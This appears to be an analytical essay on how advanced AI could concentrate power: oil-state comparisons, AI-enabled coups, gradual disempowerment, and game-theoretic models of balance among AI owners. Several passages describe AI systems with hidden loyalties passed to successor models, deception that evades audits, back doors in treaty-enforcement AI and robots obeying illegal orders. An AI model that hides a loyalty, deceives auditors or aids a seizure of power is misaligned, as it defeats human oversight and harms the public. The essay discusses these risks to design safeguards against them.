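Oil states are the closest thing today to governments that don't need their people's work. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) ask why some of them are nevertheless generous to their people. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had its own autocrat, who had ruled since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor.

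| Country | Young children who died, per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog argue that fear led Oman's rulers to provide welfare. The rulers faced serious attempts to overthrow the whole system in the 1960s and 1970s, and they used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on countries around the world. One of their methods combines similar unthreatened countries into a stand-in for each threatened one, to estimate what would have happened without the threat.

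Oman is a problem for the view that people have leverage only because rulers need their labour. The sultan could have lived on oil, but Omanis gained schools and hospitals because they could rebel. Trammell and Patel's hope that people might remain "sufficient for destruction" depends on the same kind of leverage.

In *Defining the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in their 2025 series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. A ruler who gives way under threat still has no other reason to invest in people and can return to repression later. Better surveillance would also expose rebels early, and cheap drones might make an armed uprising hopeless. This seems right if the government controls its machines securely, but it would have more to fear if rebels could capture or disable them.

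Norway has fared better with its oil wealth. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. The Intelligence Curse explains that the country had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and working courts before it found oil. It also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

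Institutions can therefore keep a government generous even when it needs people's work less. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norwegians still staff its army, police and ministries. The example would be more reassuring if Norway had stayed democratic without relying on its people for revenue and staff.

### How AI could help a small group take power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed study of the fast route. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Davidson and his colleagues stress that the danger depends on systems far more capable than those that existed when they wrote, in April 2025.

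One of the three risk factors they identify is AI that is loyal to whoever holds an office. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. If the designers also told the robots to follow the law but didn't settle which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A president could make this demand without planning a coup, because leaders like obedient staff for ordinary reasons. A war or a pandemic could also rush the decision through.

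An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or a ministry while secretly working for somebody else. Unlike a human spy, it could have a million copies. Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI companies, because AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors and could pass a hidden loyalty on to them. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims as a demonstration, but Forethought's report describes this deception as basic and easy to discover.

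The remaining factor is exclusive access to the best AI. If one company or agency had far better AI than everyone else, and only a few people in it could use the best systems without restrictions, those few would have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, lawyers and engineers working for them. Their opponents might not know what these systems could do.

Heads of state, senior military officers and the leaders of AI companies are the people best placed to use these advantages. A head of state already commands an army but faces courts, legislators and journalists, while the head of an AI company has no army but may understand the machines better than anyone who inspects them.

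A group trying to seize power could try to build a private force or subvert the state's existing one. Today, building a sizeable private army means employing thousands of people, any of whom might talk, and the government would notice long before the army was ready. With AI designers and robot factories, the group could work faster and with few or no human witnesses. It would still need land, materials and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, and enough weapons to face the national army. Building a private force would therefore require an enormous lead in technology.

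Subverting the state's own forces requires much less industry than building a private force, because the state already has the weapons. But it works only once the armed forces rely heavily on machines that can act without human soldiers. The forces would not have to be fully automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, as Singh's theory would predict. A government can guard against a private force by inspecting factories, but to guard against subversion it has to be careful about what it puts in its own army. Fear of a foreign rival might make it less careful.

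A leader could also do without soldiers for a long time. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With enough AI officials, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving supporters alone, and each case might be legal. Human officials sometimes refuse such work or leak it to the press. By the time the president did something clearly illegal, there might be nobody left in a position to object.

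After a coup, the new rulers could use AI workers to break strikes and then do without their human allies. Forethought adds that those who seize power in the country with the best AI might come to dominate other countries too.

The case for alarm is weakest where it depends on one group being far ahead. In late 2026, several companies have models of similar strength, and the models that anyone can download are only months behind. Robots also can't yet do a soldier's job. But a government wouldn't need a technical lead to get AI officials that are loyal to whoever holds office. It could buy them from an ordinary software supplier and ask that they follow the minister's instructions.

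### Losing leverage without a coup

People could also lose their influence while elections continued on schedule. Drago and Laine's The Intelligence Curse argues that rich people today often struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are scarce, hard to identify and not always willing to work for money. If AI did everything better than people, money would buy talent directly, and gifted people without money would have nothing special to offer. Those who already owned capital would keep their advantage and pass it on to their children. In the paper's best case, society would resemble a richer, more unequal Norway in which nobody could improve their social position. In a worse case, the owners would form a permanent aristocracy with almost unlimited power.

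Drago and Laine call the mechanism that leads to the worse cases the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of countries that are rich in minerals but badly governed. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they expect a financial return. If schooling a child costs a government $150,000 and the adult later pays $400,000 in taxes, the government makes money as well as helping the child. If the adult can never find work, the schooling still helps the child, but the government doesn't get its money back. Drago and Laine use this to answer the common claim that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the government would have lost its financial reason to pay them.

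They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If rich democracies came to depend on a few AI companies for anything like that share of their revenue, it would be a sign that the curse had begun.

Competition between states could add to the pressure. The Intelligence Curse takes an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were excellent but scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth then spread more evenly. Robots might have the opposite effect, because a state could win wars without arming its citizens.

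But looking after people would cost very little in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a country produces $80,000 per person and pays everyone $20,000 a year, a quarter of its output. If output rises tenfold, the same payment takes 2.5%. Now suppose a rival pays its people nothing, reinvests everything and doubles its output every year. If both countries started at the same size and the first always spent 2.5% of its output on its people, it would be only 12% smaller after ten years. If it kept the payment at $20,000 while output grew, the gap would be smaller still. Competition alone would therefore put little pressure on a government to let people starve.

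The Intelligence Curse accepts that abundance would ease the pressure. It replies that greed and rivalry have no natural stopping point, and that people without power should not count on any arrangement lasting. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the danger would then lie less in what governments must do to survive than in what they could choose to do if nobody could stop them.

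The comparison with oil is also weakened by how quickly a rival can overtake an AI model, sometimes within months, while an oil field keeps its value whatever neighbouring producers do. AI companies may therefore earn less than oil companies from simply owning the resource. If Growiec and colleagues are right that most income will go to the owners of chips and robots, those owners would be more comparable to oil companies. They would be easier to tax than software companies because a government can locate a data centre, and the revenue would help voters as long as voters controlled the government.

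*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. As AI takes over more of the work, people would lose influence over all three. Nobody would have to plan this, because each step would save somebody money. Each loss would also make the others worse. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend some of their profits on changing the law, and AI-written media could make the change seem natural.

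One objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, somebody must still be giving the orders. Humanity as a whole would not have lost control, though most people might have. The argument would then be close to Drago and Laine's, with the owners as the winners.

A stronger objection is that people would foresee this and could vote to tax AI companies or reserve certain jobs for humans long before their labour was worthless. Kulveit and his co-authors might answer that each country would hesitate to give up an advantage its rivals were using. Voters have sometimes accepted such a disadvantage, as with limits on working hours and child labour, but those reforms came when workers could still strike.

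The slow route can also make a coup easier. Forethought points out that a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, and that this would leave them less able to resist a seizure of power. A leader might then meet little opposition from people who depend on a monthly payment that the leader could stop.

### Several suppliers, audits and shared access

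Forethought's safeguards aim to ensure that a plotter always needs the cooperation of people who could say no. One is to buy military AI from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on how many of them a plotter would need. Suppose each supplier's machines have a 10% chance of hiding a loyalty to a plotter, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance that a plot has enough machines |
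|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% |
| Three suppliers, and a plot needs the machines of two | 2.8% |
| Three suppliers, and the machines of any one are enough | 27.1% |
| Three suppliers that all rely on the same AI system, which has the 10% risk | 10% |

Adding suppliers increases the danger if each one provides enough robots to seize the capital. It does not help if they all use one company's AI to design their machines. Forethought therefore recommends that both the suppliers and the AI projects behind them be independent, and that no single supplier's machines be enough for a coup. This would raise an army's costs and make its robots work together less well.

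Audits are meant to find hidden loyalties in AI models. An auditor, ideally an outsider with full access, would examine the model, its training data and the records of how its developers built it. But if one company is far ahead, perhaps nobody else understands its models well enough to audit them. The company could use its own AI, but that AI might have the same hidden loyalty. If the loyalty entered the company's internal systems first, an army that inspects a robot on delivery may be years too late, because those systems could have spent that time preparing the robot to pass.

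The report also recommends that companies share their best AI with legislators, auditors, employees and, where it is safe, the public. A parliament with its own expert AI could check what the president's AI was doing. But some abilities, such as designing weapons, are dangerous in anyone's hands. Forethought would put those under the supervision of several government bodies instead of sharing them widely. This limits the risk from terrorists but leaves more power with officials.

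A single national AI project would make this choice harder. It might reduce reckless racing and be easier to protect from foreign thieves. But it would leave no independent company able to check its models, and would put the best systems under one chain of command.

Inside companies, Forethought recommends strong, independent boards. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 shows how few people can hold formal control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects a majority of its board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. Public shareholders have almost no control. The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three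 of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed by amendment.

Such votes decide who runs a company and on what terms, but they don't let anyone secretly command its AI systems. Concentrated control could even protect a safeguard from investors who found it too expensive. But the safeguard would then depend on the judgement of a handful of people, and outsiders would have few ways to replace them.

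The hardest problem is that a leader who wants power could remove the safeguards first. Forethought has several answers. A government can't rewrite its suppliers' contracts on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder could prevent most attempts. And since nobody knows today who will be in a position to take over, nearly everyone has a reason to want safeguards. This last answer may be the weakest, because some people already have a good idea of who would be in charge. Contracts would be most useful before a coup, while the plotter still had to appear to obey the law, and wouldn't stop one that had begun.

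### Whether a machine's refusal could replace a soldier's

Law-following AI refuses illegal orders, even from someone with the authority to command it. If it worked, a robot army could obey lawful orders in war but refuse to carry out a coup. Today's military AI instead follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law.

A robot that reliably refused to join a coup would be better than a human officer in one respect. The officers in Singh's interviews mostly joined the side they expected to win. A robot has no career to protect and no fear of a firing squad, so a false report that the rest of the army had already changed sides need not affect its decision. Unpopular coups can succeed because officers join when they expect others to, and a reliable refusal would interrupt that process.

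Robots running the same model would tend to all obey an order or all refuse it. Suppose a coup needs ten units and each would obey with a probability of 80%. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are robots running the same model and receive the same order, the chance is 80%. With two independently built models, each running five robots, it is 64%. A single model would have to refuse 89% of the time, instead of 20%, to give as much protection as the ten independent units.

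The comparison overstates how well human soldiers guard against a coup, since soldiers in real units watch each other and may all switch sides together. But a plotter still can't know beforehand what human soldiers will do, as the Soviet plotters found. A commander with a copy of the robots' software could learn a good deal about how they would respond to an order before giving it.

Refusal also has to work in a robot, and *RoboHarm* found that models refuse far less often when controlling a robot than in text. Better training could close this gap, but a machine would still need a way to determine what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the other is acting illegally. A human officer can check the facts by phoning a colleague, looking out of the window or reading several newspapers, but a robot may have only the information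 its commander gives it, and the commander could lie.

Forethought considers three ways of settling cases where the machines' rules are unclear, and finds a danger in each. If the machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, those writers gain power that nobody else can check. If they defer to a court or committee, its members could stage the coup themselves. People would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but machines trained to defer to it might not. If the machines interpret the text for themselves, somebody may find a loophole. Its main advice is to test the rules beforehand on an enormous number of strange cases. This should help, but it can't cover everything.

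Somebody has to write the rules and train the machines to follow them. An owner with full control of a model can retrain it to follow different rules, whereas a general can't quickly change a soldier's conscience, which comes from parents, schools, friends and religion. Law-following AI therefore protects the public only if the person who gives the orders can't also change the training, which again means dividing control among several people or institutions.

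Forethought also suggests leaving some decisions with people who could refuse. Each officer could command only a small group of robots, so that a general would still have to persuade many officers. Large operations could need the approval of several officials, with a court able to veto them. More speculatively, a country could forbid AI weapons to fire on its own citizens and rely on human soldiers to put down any armed uprising.

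That rule would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse where it matters most, but the army would still have the robots. A commander who got around the rule could use them against the human soldiers as well as the public. The report therefore proposes an emergency off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Someone outside the chain of command would have to hold it, and that person could disarm the country during a war.

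## Whether a balance among many AI owners would last

Dividing AI labour among many owners might protect them from each other, much as dividing control among people who can refuse may protect a country from its own rulers. Suppose a hundred owners have AI fleets of about the same size. An owner who attacked all the others would lose, so none could overturn the arrangement alone. But several could act together, and the fleets might not stay the same size.

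### Property as a convention

The most hopeful argument is that owners would respect each other's property because each expects the others to do so. Guive calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement people settle on because they expect everyone else to. Guive's main example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take all of it, and they would easily win a war. Guive thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because seizing the wealth would make people everywhere lose trust in property and stop investing.

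American households own well over $150 trillion, so seizing Alaska would make other Americans less than 1% richer. A loss of confidence that reduced their wealth by 1% would cancel the gain.

Fear of being robbed next is a weaker deterrent than it seems, though. Suppose ten owners have 10 units of wealth each, and nine of them rob the tenth. Each of the nine now has 11.1. If the robberies continue, with victims picked at random, until one owner has everything, each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of ending up with all 100 units, which is still 11.1 on average. An owner who doesn't mind risk would therefore join the first robbery unless it destroyed more than a tenth of all wealth. With a hundred owners, destroying just over a hundredth would be enough to deter them. Most people would hold back anyway, because they would hate losing everything far more than they would enjoy being ten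 times richer, but an owner who simply wants as much wealth as possible might still join.

As evidence of how much seizing property can destroy, Guive points to War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. By 1921 Russia's large factories were producing about a fifth of what they had made in 1913. Civil war caused some of the collapse, but peasants who expected to lose their grain also had little reason to plant it. Robots would keep planting without that incentive, so the damage in an automated economy would come mainly from owners who stopped building factories or built robot guards instead. That damage might be smaller and slower than Russia's.

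Guive argues that the convention would fail if one agent could manage without everyone else, if a group coordinated so well that it no longer needed shared rules, or if there were a sharp line between those whose property counts and those whose property doesn't. Guive is writing about AI systems with their own interests, but the same weaknesses would apply to human owners.

The sharp line is the most worrying for people who own no AI labour. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land despite its treaties with them, and settlers went on buying land and building railways, confident in their own titles. Guive replies that the removal was a mistake for the United States, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and made later wars worse. But the convention argument works only if the removal also made settlers fear for their own farms, and mostly it didn't.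 Guive's more reassuring example is a man who sells ice cream on a beach and is safe from Amazon, though Amazon is vastly better organised. He and Amazon are under the same courts, which in practice the Cherokees and the settlers were not.

Owners could also back the convention with force. Deterrence works if a victim could tell who had attacked and, even after a surprise attack, could still do more harm than the attack was worth. Bystanders help because an attacker may win and still end up weaker than they are. If an owner with 100 robots attacks an equal, loses 60 and captures 40 intact, it ends up with 80 while its neighbours still have 100 each. But if it captures 80, it ends up with 120. Deterrence by bystanders therefore depends on owners being able to disable their machines before an enemy can take them over.

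Joint enforcement, in which the other owners punish a robber, works only if they agree on who broke the rules, share the burden, and are together stronger than the robber. It therefore doesn't threaten a group that owns more than half of the robots.

### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Tom Davidson describes this problem in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest. He imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant without attacking anyone. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to exclude anyone.

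Davidson thinks this fear might not protect the 49. Some people would take the risk, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might convince the 51 that no smaller group would ever have as good a reason to split off. AI might let them make a binding promise. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds ideology and government the most convincing of these.

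In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out where such a process would stop if nobody could make binding promises. In the simplest version of their model, everyone thinks ahead, and any group with more than half of the power can expel the rest, who get nothing. A group is safe if no smaller group within it is both safe itself and strong enough to expel the others.

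A single owner is safe, but two are not, because one is always at least slightly stronger and can expel the other. Three owners of nearly equal strength are safe. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger partner, so it refuses. Four are not safe, because three can expel the fourth and then remain stable. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. Seven are safe because three of them are too weak to expel the other four, and a group of four, five or six that expelled the rest would then shrink to three itself. Each safe number is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

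A bloc of 51 would not hold together, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20. Those 20 can foresee this, so they have no reason to join. A bloc of 63 would hold. Foresight stops the process early, but the 37 owners left out still lose everything. Members of the ruling bloc divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each prefers weak partners, and the 63 weakest owners would shut out the 37 strongest. An owner might keep its fleet small to seem a better partner.

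If 51 owners could make a binding promise never to split, they would need no more members, and 49 owners would be left out instead of 37. A technology that makes promises binding could prevent a war between two rivals, but it could also help a majority gang up on a minority. Guive doubts that such promises would be fully reliable, because one party could hide a back door in an AI system built to enforce a treaty, and less capable parties might not be able to inspect it.

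A defensive advantage would help the outsiders in this example. Suppose attackers need twice their victims' strength, or two-thirds of the total power. The safe numbers become 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61 and 92, and only eight of the hundred owners are left out. But a defensive advantage doesn't help in every case. Sixty-three owners are safe under simple majority, but under the two-thirds rule 61 of them could expel the other two.

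These balances are also fragile. If one of the 63 owners went bankrupt, the strongest 31 of the remaining 62 would have just over half of the power and could expel the other 31. Unequal growth would have the same effect. Suppose that slightly fewer than half of the members double their fleets every six months, while the others double theirs every year:

| Owners in the balance | How many grow faster | Lead each needs for a joint majority | Time to get it |
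|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 12 months |
| 7 | 3 | 33% | 5 months |
| 15 | 7 | 14% | 10 weeks |
| 31 | 15 | 7% | 5 weeks |
| 63 | 31 | 3% | 17 days |

A balance among three owners can last even if their AI fleets differ greatly, but a balance among 63 owners requires the fleets to be almost identical. Few real industries have stayed that evenly divided for long.

Which numbers of owners are safe depends on what happens when two equally strong sides face each other. In *Dollar voting*, a model in which wealth is the only source of power, any group with more than half of the wealth can take everything, but two owners with half each are deadlocked. Three equal owners are therefore not safe, because two can rob the third and then hold half each. Four are safe, because two would be deadlocked against the other two, and three who robbed the fourth would then be unsafe themselves. Wealth can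 stay split equally among 2, 4, 8 or 16 owners, and so on, or one owner can hold half of it. A plan should therefore not depend on having exactly 63 owners. In both models, a group is safe when the smaller groups that could overthrow it are not safe themselves.

J. S. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) studies a wider class of such games, in which any coalition can rob a weaker one at no cost and with no risk of failure. A balance of power can still emerge, but it contains only a finite number of ways to divide the wealth. Ordinary business shifts wealth by small amounts every day, so trade alone would keep moving owners away from those divisions. Making power depend on the number of players rather than their wealth doesn't reliably fix this. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015) studies games in which a majority of the players affected by a robbery can carry it out, and finds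 that no balance treats all players alike when their number is even and at least four.

Production adds another difficulty, because an efficient economy gives machines to whoever can use them best, and the balance of power may not support that division. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) finds that the balance is typically too delicate to support every efficient division. A broader solution, which the paper calls the legitimate set, can support all of them for many ways of measuring power. This fits Guive's view that power alone does not explain why property is secure today. Owners who relied on power alone might have to give up some useful trades to keep their fleets evenly matched.

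### Owners who keep building

The coalition models start with a given distribution of power. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, asks how that distribution changes when everyone can build more. Power here means anything that takes resources to build, wears out without upkeep and improves its holder's chance of winning disputes, from lobbyists and connections to weapons. The players can be individuals, families or social groups. In each period they inherit power from their predecessors, decide how much to add, and compete for a prize.

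Papazyan makes two substantive assumptions. Building power faster costs disproportionately more, so nobody can race ahead cheaply. And each player's chance of winning depends on differences in power, as in Hirshleifer's difference formula for two-sided contests. With N players, player i wins with probability

p_i = e^(λx_i) / (e^(λx_1) + … + e^(λx_N)),

where x is a player's power and λ measures how strongly power affects the outcome. It follows that a little more power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate

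λp(1 − p).

This is highest when p is one half. Two opposing effects follow from it. Under the Red Queen effect, closely matched rivals push each other to keep building and nobody gets ahead. Under the discouragement effect, players who are far behind stop trying, and the leader can relax too.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, λ is 4, and the marginal cost of maintaining power is 0.5. A player then maintains its power only if 4p(1 − p) is more than 0.5, where p is its chance of winning, so p must be between about 15% and 85%. Six equal players each have a 17% chance, so they all maintain their power. Seven equal players each have a 14% chance, so they let their power decline, and a small difference between them can decide who stays in the contest. A player with no serious rivals keeps building power until its chance of winning is about 85%.

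Papazyan's main result is that equality among powerful players becomes unstable above a certain population size, while dictatorships and small oligarchies can remain stable in societies of any size if there is no tight limit on how much power one player can hold. Papazyan presents this as an explanation of the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that a few people end up running every large organisation.

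The result does not show that large societies must become unequal, because the main model holds the prize fixed while the number of players grows. In the example, a hundred equal players would maintain their power if the prize were worth at least 12.6. If the prize grew in proportion to the number of players, from 1 for six players to 16.7 for a hundred, equality would survive. Papazyan confirms in an appendix that equality can last in a large society whose resources grow fast enough. He adds that the evidence mostly suggests population size has no lasting effect on resources per person, which implies that the prize grows roughly in proportion to population.

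Another of Papazyan's conditions allows a different equality, in which nobody has any power. Among a hundred unarmed owners, a first unit of power is worth only about 0.04, so nobody builds it if it costs more than that. This peace could survive small disturbances. But an owner who got far enough ahead to win 15% of the time would gain by building more, and would end up winning 85% of the time. A sudden breakthrough in AI might give an owner that lead.

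Patience also changes the result. If players care enough about the future, the only stable outcome is equality at the maximum level of power, because building power requires a temporary sacrifice and brings a lasting benefit. Papazyan sets this case aside as uninformative, but owners of AI labour could well be patient, especially if they were states or expected to live very long lives. They would be equal but would spend heavily on power for ever. In two-sided contests, however, a longer future can favour war when one victory ends the contest for good. Papazyan's model may make patience look safer than it is, because its players can never eliminate each other.

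### How many players there really are

Acemoglu and another economist, James Robinson, are more optimistic about competition. Their model, as Papazyan describes it, has only two players, civil society and the state or its elites. When the two are closely matched, each has to keep up with the other, and the country stays in a "narrow corridor" that leads to a strong state and a society strong enough to control it. Outside the corridor, one side gives up and the other dominates. Players above a certain level of power can also add to it more easily. Papazyan finds that domination can arise without this advantage, and that the corridor narrows and eventually disappears as more players are added.

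The two models agree more than this suggests, because what matters is the number of players who can seriously compete, not the number of people. Three hundred million citizens can count as one player if unions, political parties and courts let them act together, or as millions of weak players if nothing does.

AI labour could raise or lower that number. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. In the numerical example, that is few enough for them to keep each other in check if they stay closely matched. If robots became cheap enough for every town to own a fleet, there might be thousands of players.

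Civil society might also drop out of the contest once the state no longer needed people's work. If full automation cut civil society's chance of winning a dispute with the state from 50% to 10%, that chance would fall below the 15% at which players in the example give up. The corridor would then close even though the number of players had not grown. Citizens who owned AI labour together, such as through a public fund that voters controlled, might be able to stay in the contest.

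Cheap AI labour could make an equal world more stable and an unequal one worse, because it makes power cheaper. If the cost of upkeep in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.05, players keep up as long as their chance of winning is above about 1.3%, so as many as 78 equals can coexist instead of six. But a dictator would keep building until it won almost 99% of the time, instead of 85%. Papazyan similarly argues that raising λ solves only a "last-mile problem" for societies already close to equality and speeds up the concentration of power in others.

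The fall in cost would have to reach everybody, and upkeep might not get cheaper at all. AI models go out of date within months, so an owner might have to replace much of its power every year to keep the same amount. In the model, faster wear raises the cost of upkeep and reduces the number of equals who can coexist.

AI labour also makes it less safe to assume that building power faster costs disproportionately more. That rising cost is what stops a leader from racing ahead. Armies, parties and lobbying firms fit the assumption well, because they have to find and train suitable people. An owner whose robots build robots might grow twice as fast for little more than twice the cost, at least until chips, energy or minerals ran short. Papazyan allows power to get cheaper for those who already have a lot, but still assumes that the cost rises steeply with speed. If it didn't, a small lead could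 become large before rivals had time to respond.

### Claims on things that nobody clearly owns

Owners could also upset a balance without robbing anyone, by taking resources that no one clearly owns yet. Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, point out that AI makes some resources valuable before anyone has settled who owns them. Writers and photographers put their work online for years without knowing that it would become training data. The New York Times has sued OpenAI for using its articles, and Getty Images has sued Stability AI for using its pictures. OpenAI replies that copyright law allows "fair use" of public material. Beraja and Yuchtman suggest that the companies are betting that courts and regulators will approve what the companies have already done.

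They expect similar disputes over genetic data, the low-altitude airspace that delivery drones need, pavements, radio frequencies, and deep-sea organisms that might yield drugs. Some of these disputes have already started. For example, Amazon has lobbied the American aviation regulator for more freedom to fly its drones. The answers that AI models give are contested too, since competitors use them for training. OpenAI used other people's text without asking, and it now wants to stop others from using its models' answers.

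Beraja and Yuchtman expect people to fight these disputes through lawsuits, regulation and politics, with very large profits for whoever wins. This is much better than war, but it bypasses the protection that a convention provides. If 51 owners seized the factories of the other 49, every factory owner would be alarmed. But other owners might see no precedent to fear if a regulator gave three companies the airspace over every large city, because nobody would have lost anything they clearly owned. The three companies could gain a lasting advantage while all existing property stayed secure.

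Some solutions are fairly ordinary. Governments already auction radio frequencies, and Beraja and Yuchtman propose auctions and zoning for airspace, as well as public collections of genetic data with strong privacy rules. An auction makes the winner pay, and the public can share the proceeds. But the richest owner could still win every time, so a government that wanted to preserve a balance would also have to limit how much each bidder could buy.

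Courts may rule too late, because cases take years and an AI company can become dominant in less time. Beraja and Yuchtman also warn that the companies with the most at stake could use their influence over the media to shape the rules.

### Where the models pull in different directions

The conditions that would keep a balance stable are partly at odds. A change that strengthens it in one model can weaken it in another:

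| Change | Property as a convention | Coalitions | Papazyan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More owners | Helps, since robbing one brings each of the others less | Fleets have to be more nearly equal | Hurts, unless the prize grows too |
| Owners who think further ahead | Helps, since they worry more about precedent | Helps those inside the ruling group | Helps |
| Binding promises | Help if every owner takes part | Help a bare majority to shut out the rest | Not included |
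| Cheaper arms for everyone | May hurt, since robbery costs less | No effect, since only shares of power count | Helps if power is already nearly equal |
| Some owners growing much faster | Hurts once they can do without the others | Hurts, sometimes within weeks | Hurts once the others give up |

Only the last change is harmful in every column. Owners would therefore need to grow at similar rates for any of these balances to last, and that is hard to arrange unless technology spreads quickly or they agree to limit their growth. The effect of the number of owners is less clear. Five owners would be easier to keep roughly equal than five thousand, but power would already be concentrated in very few hands.

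Binding promises would be safest if every owner signed at once, because a promise among only some of them could begin a coalition against the others. Even a promise among all owners would leave out people who have no AI labour. These people have nothing to contribute to a coalition and no existing power they could use to gain more, so they would depend on owners choosing to include them in the convention, or on a government they could still control.
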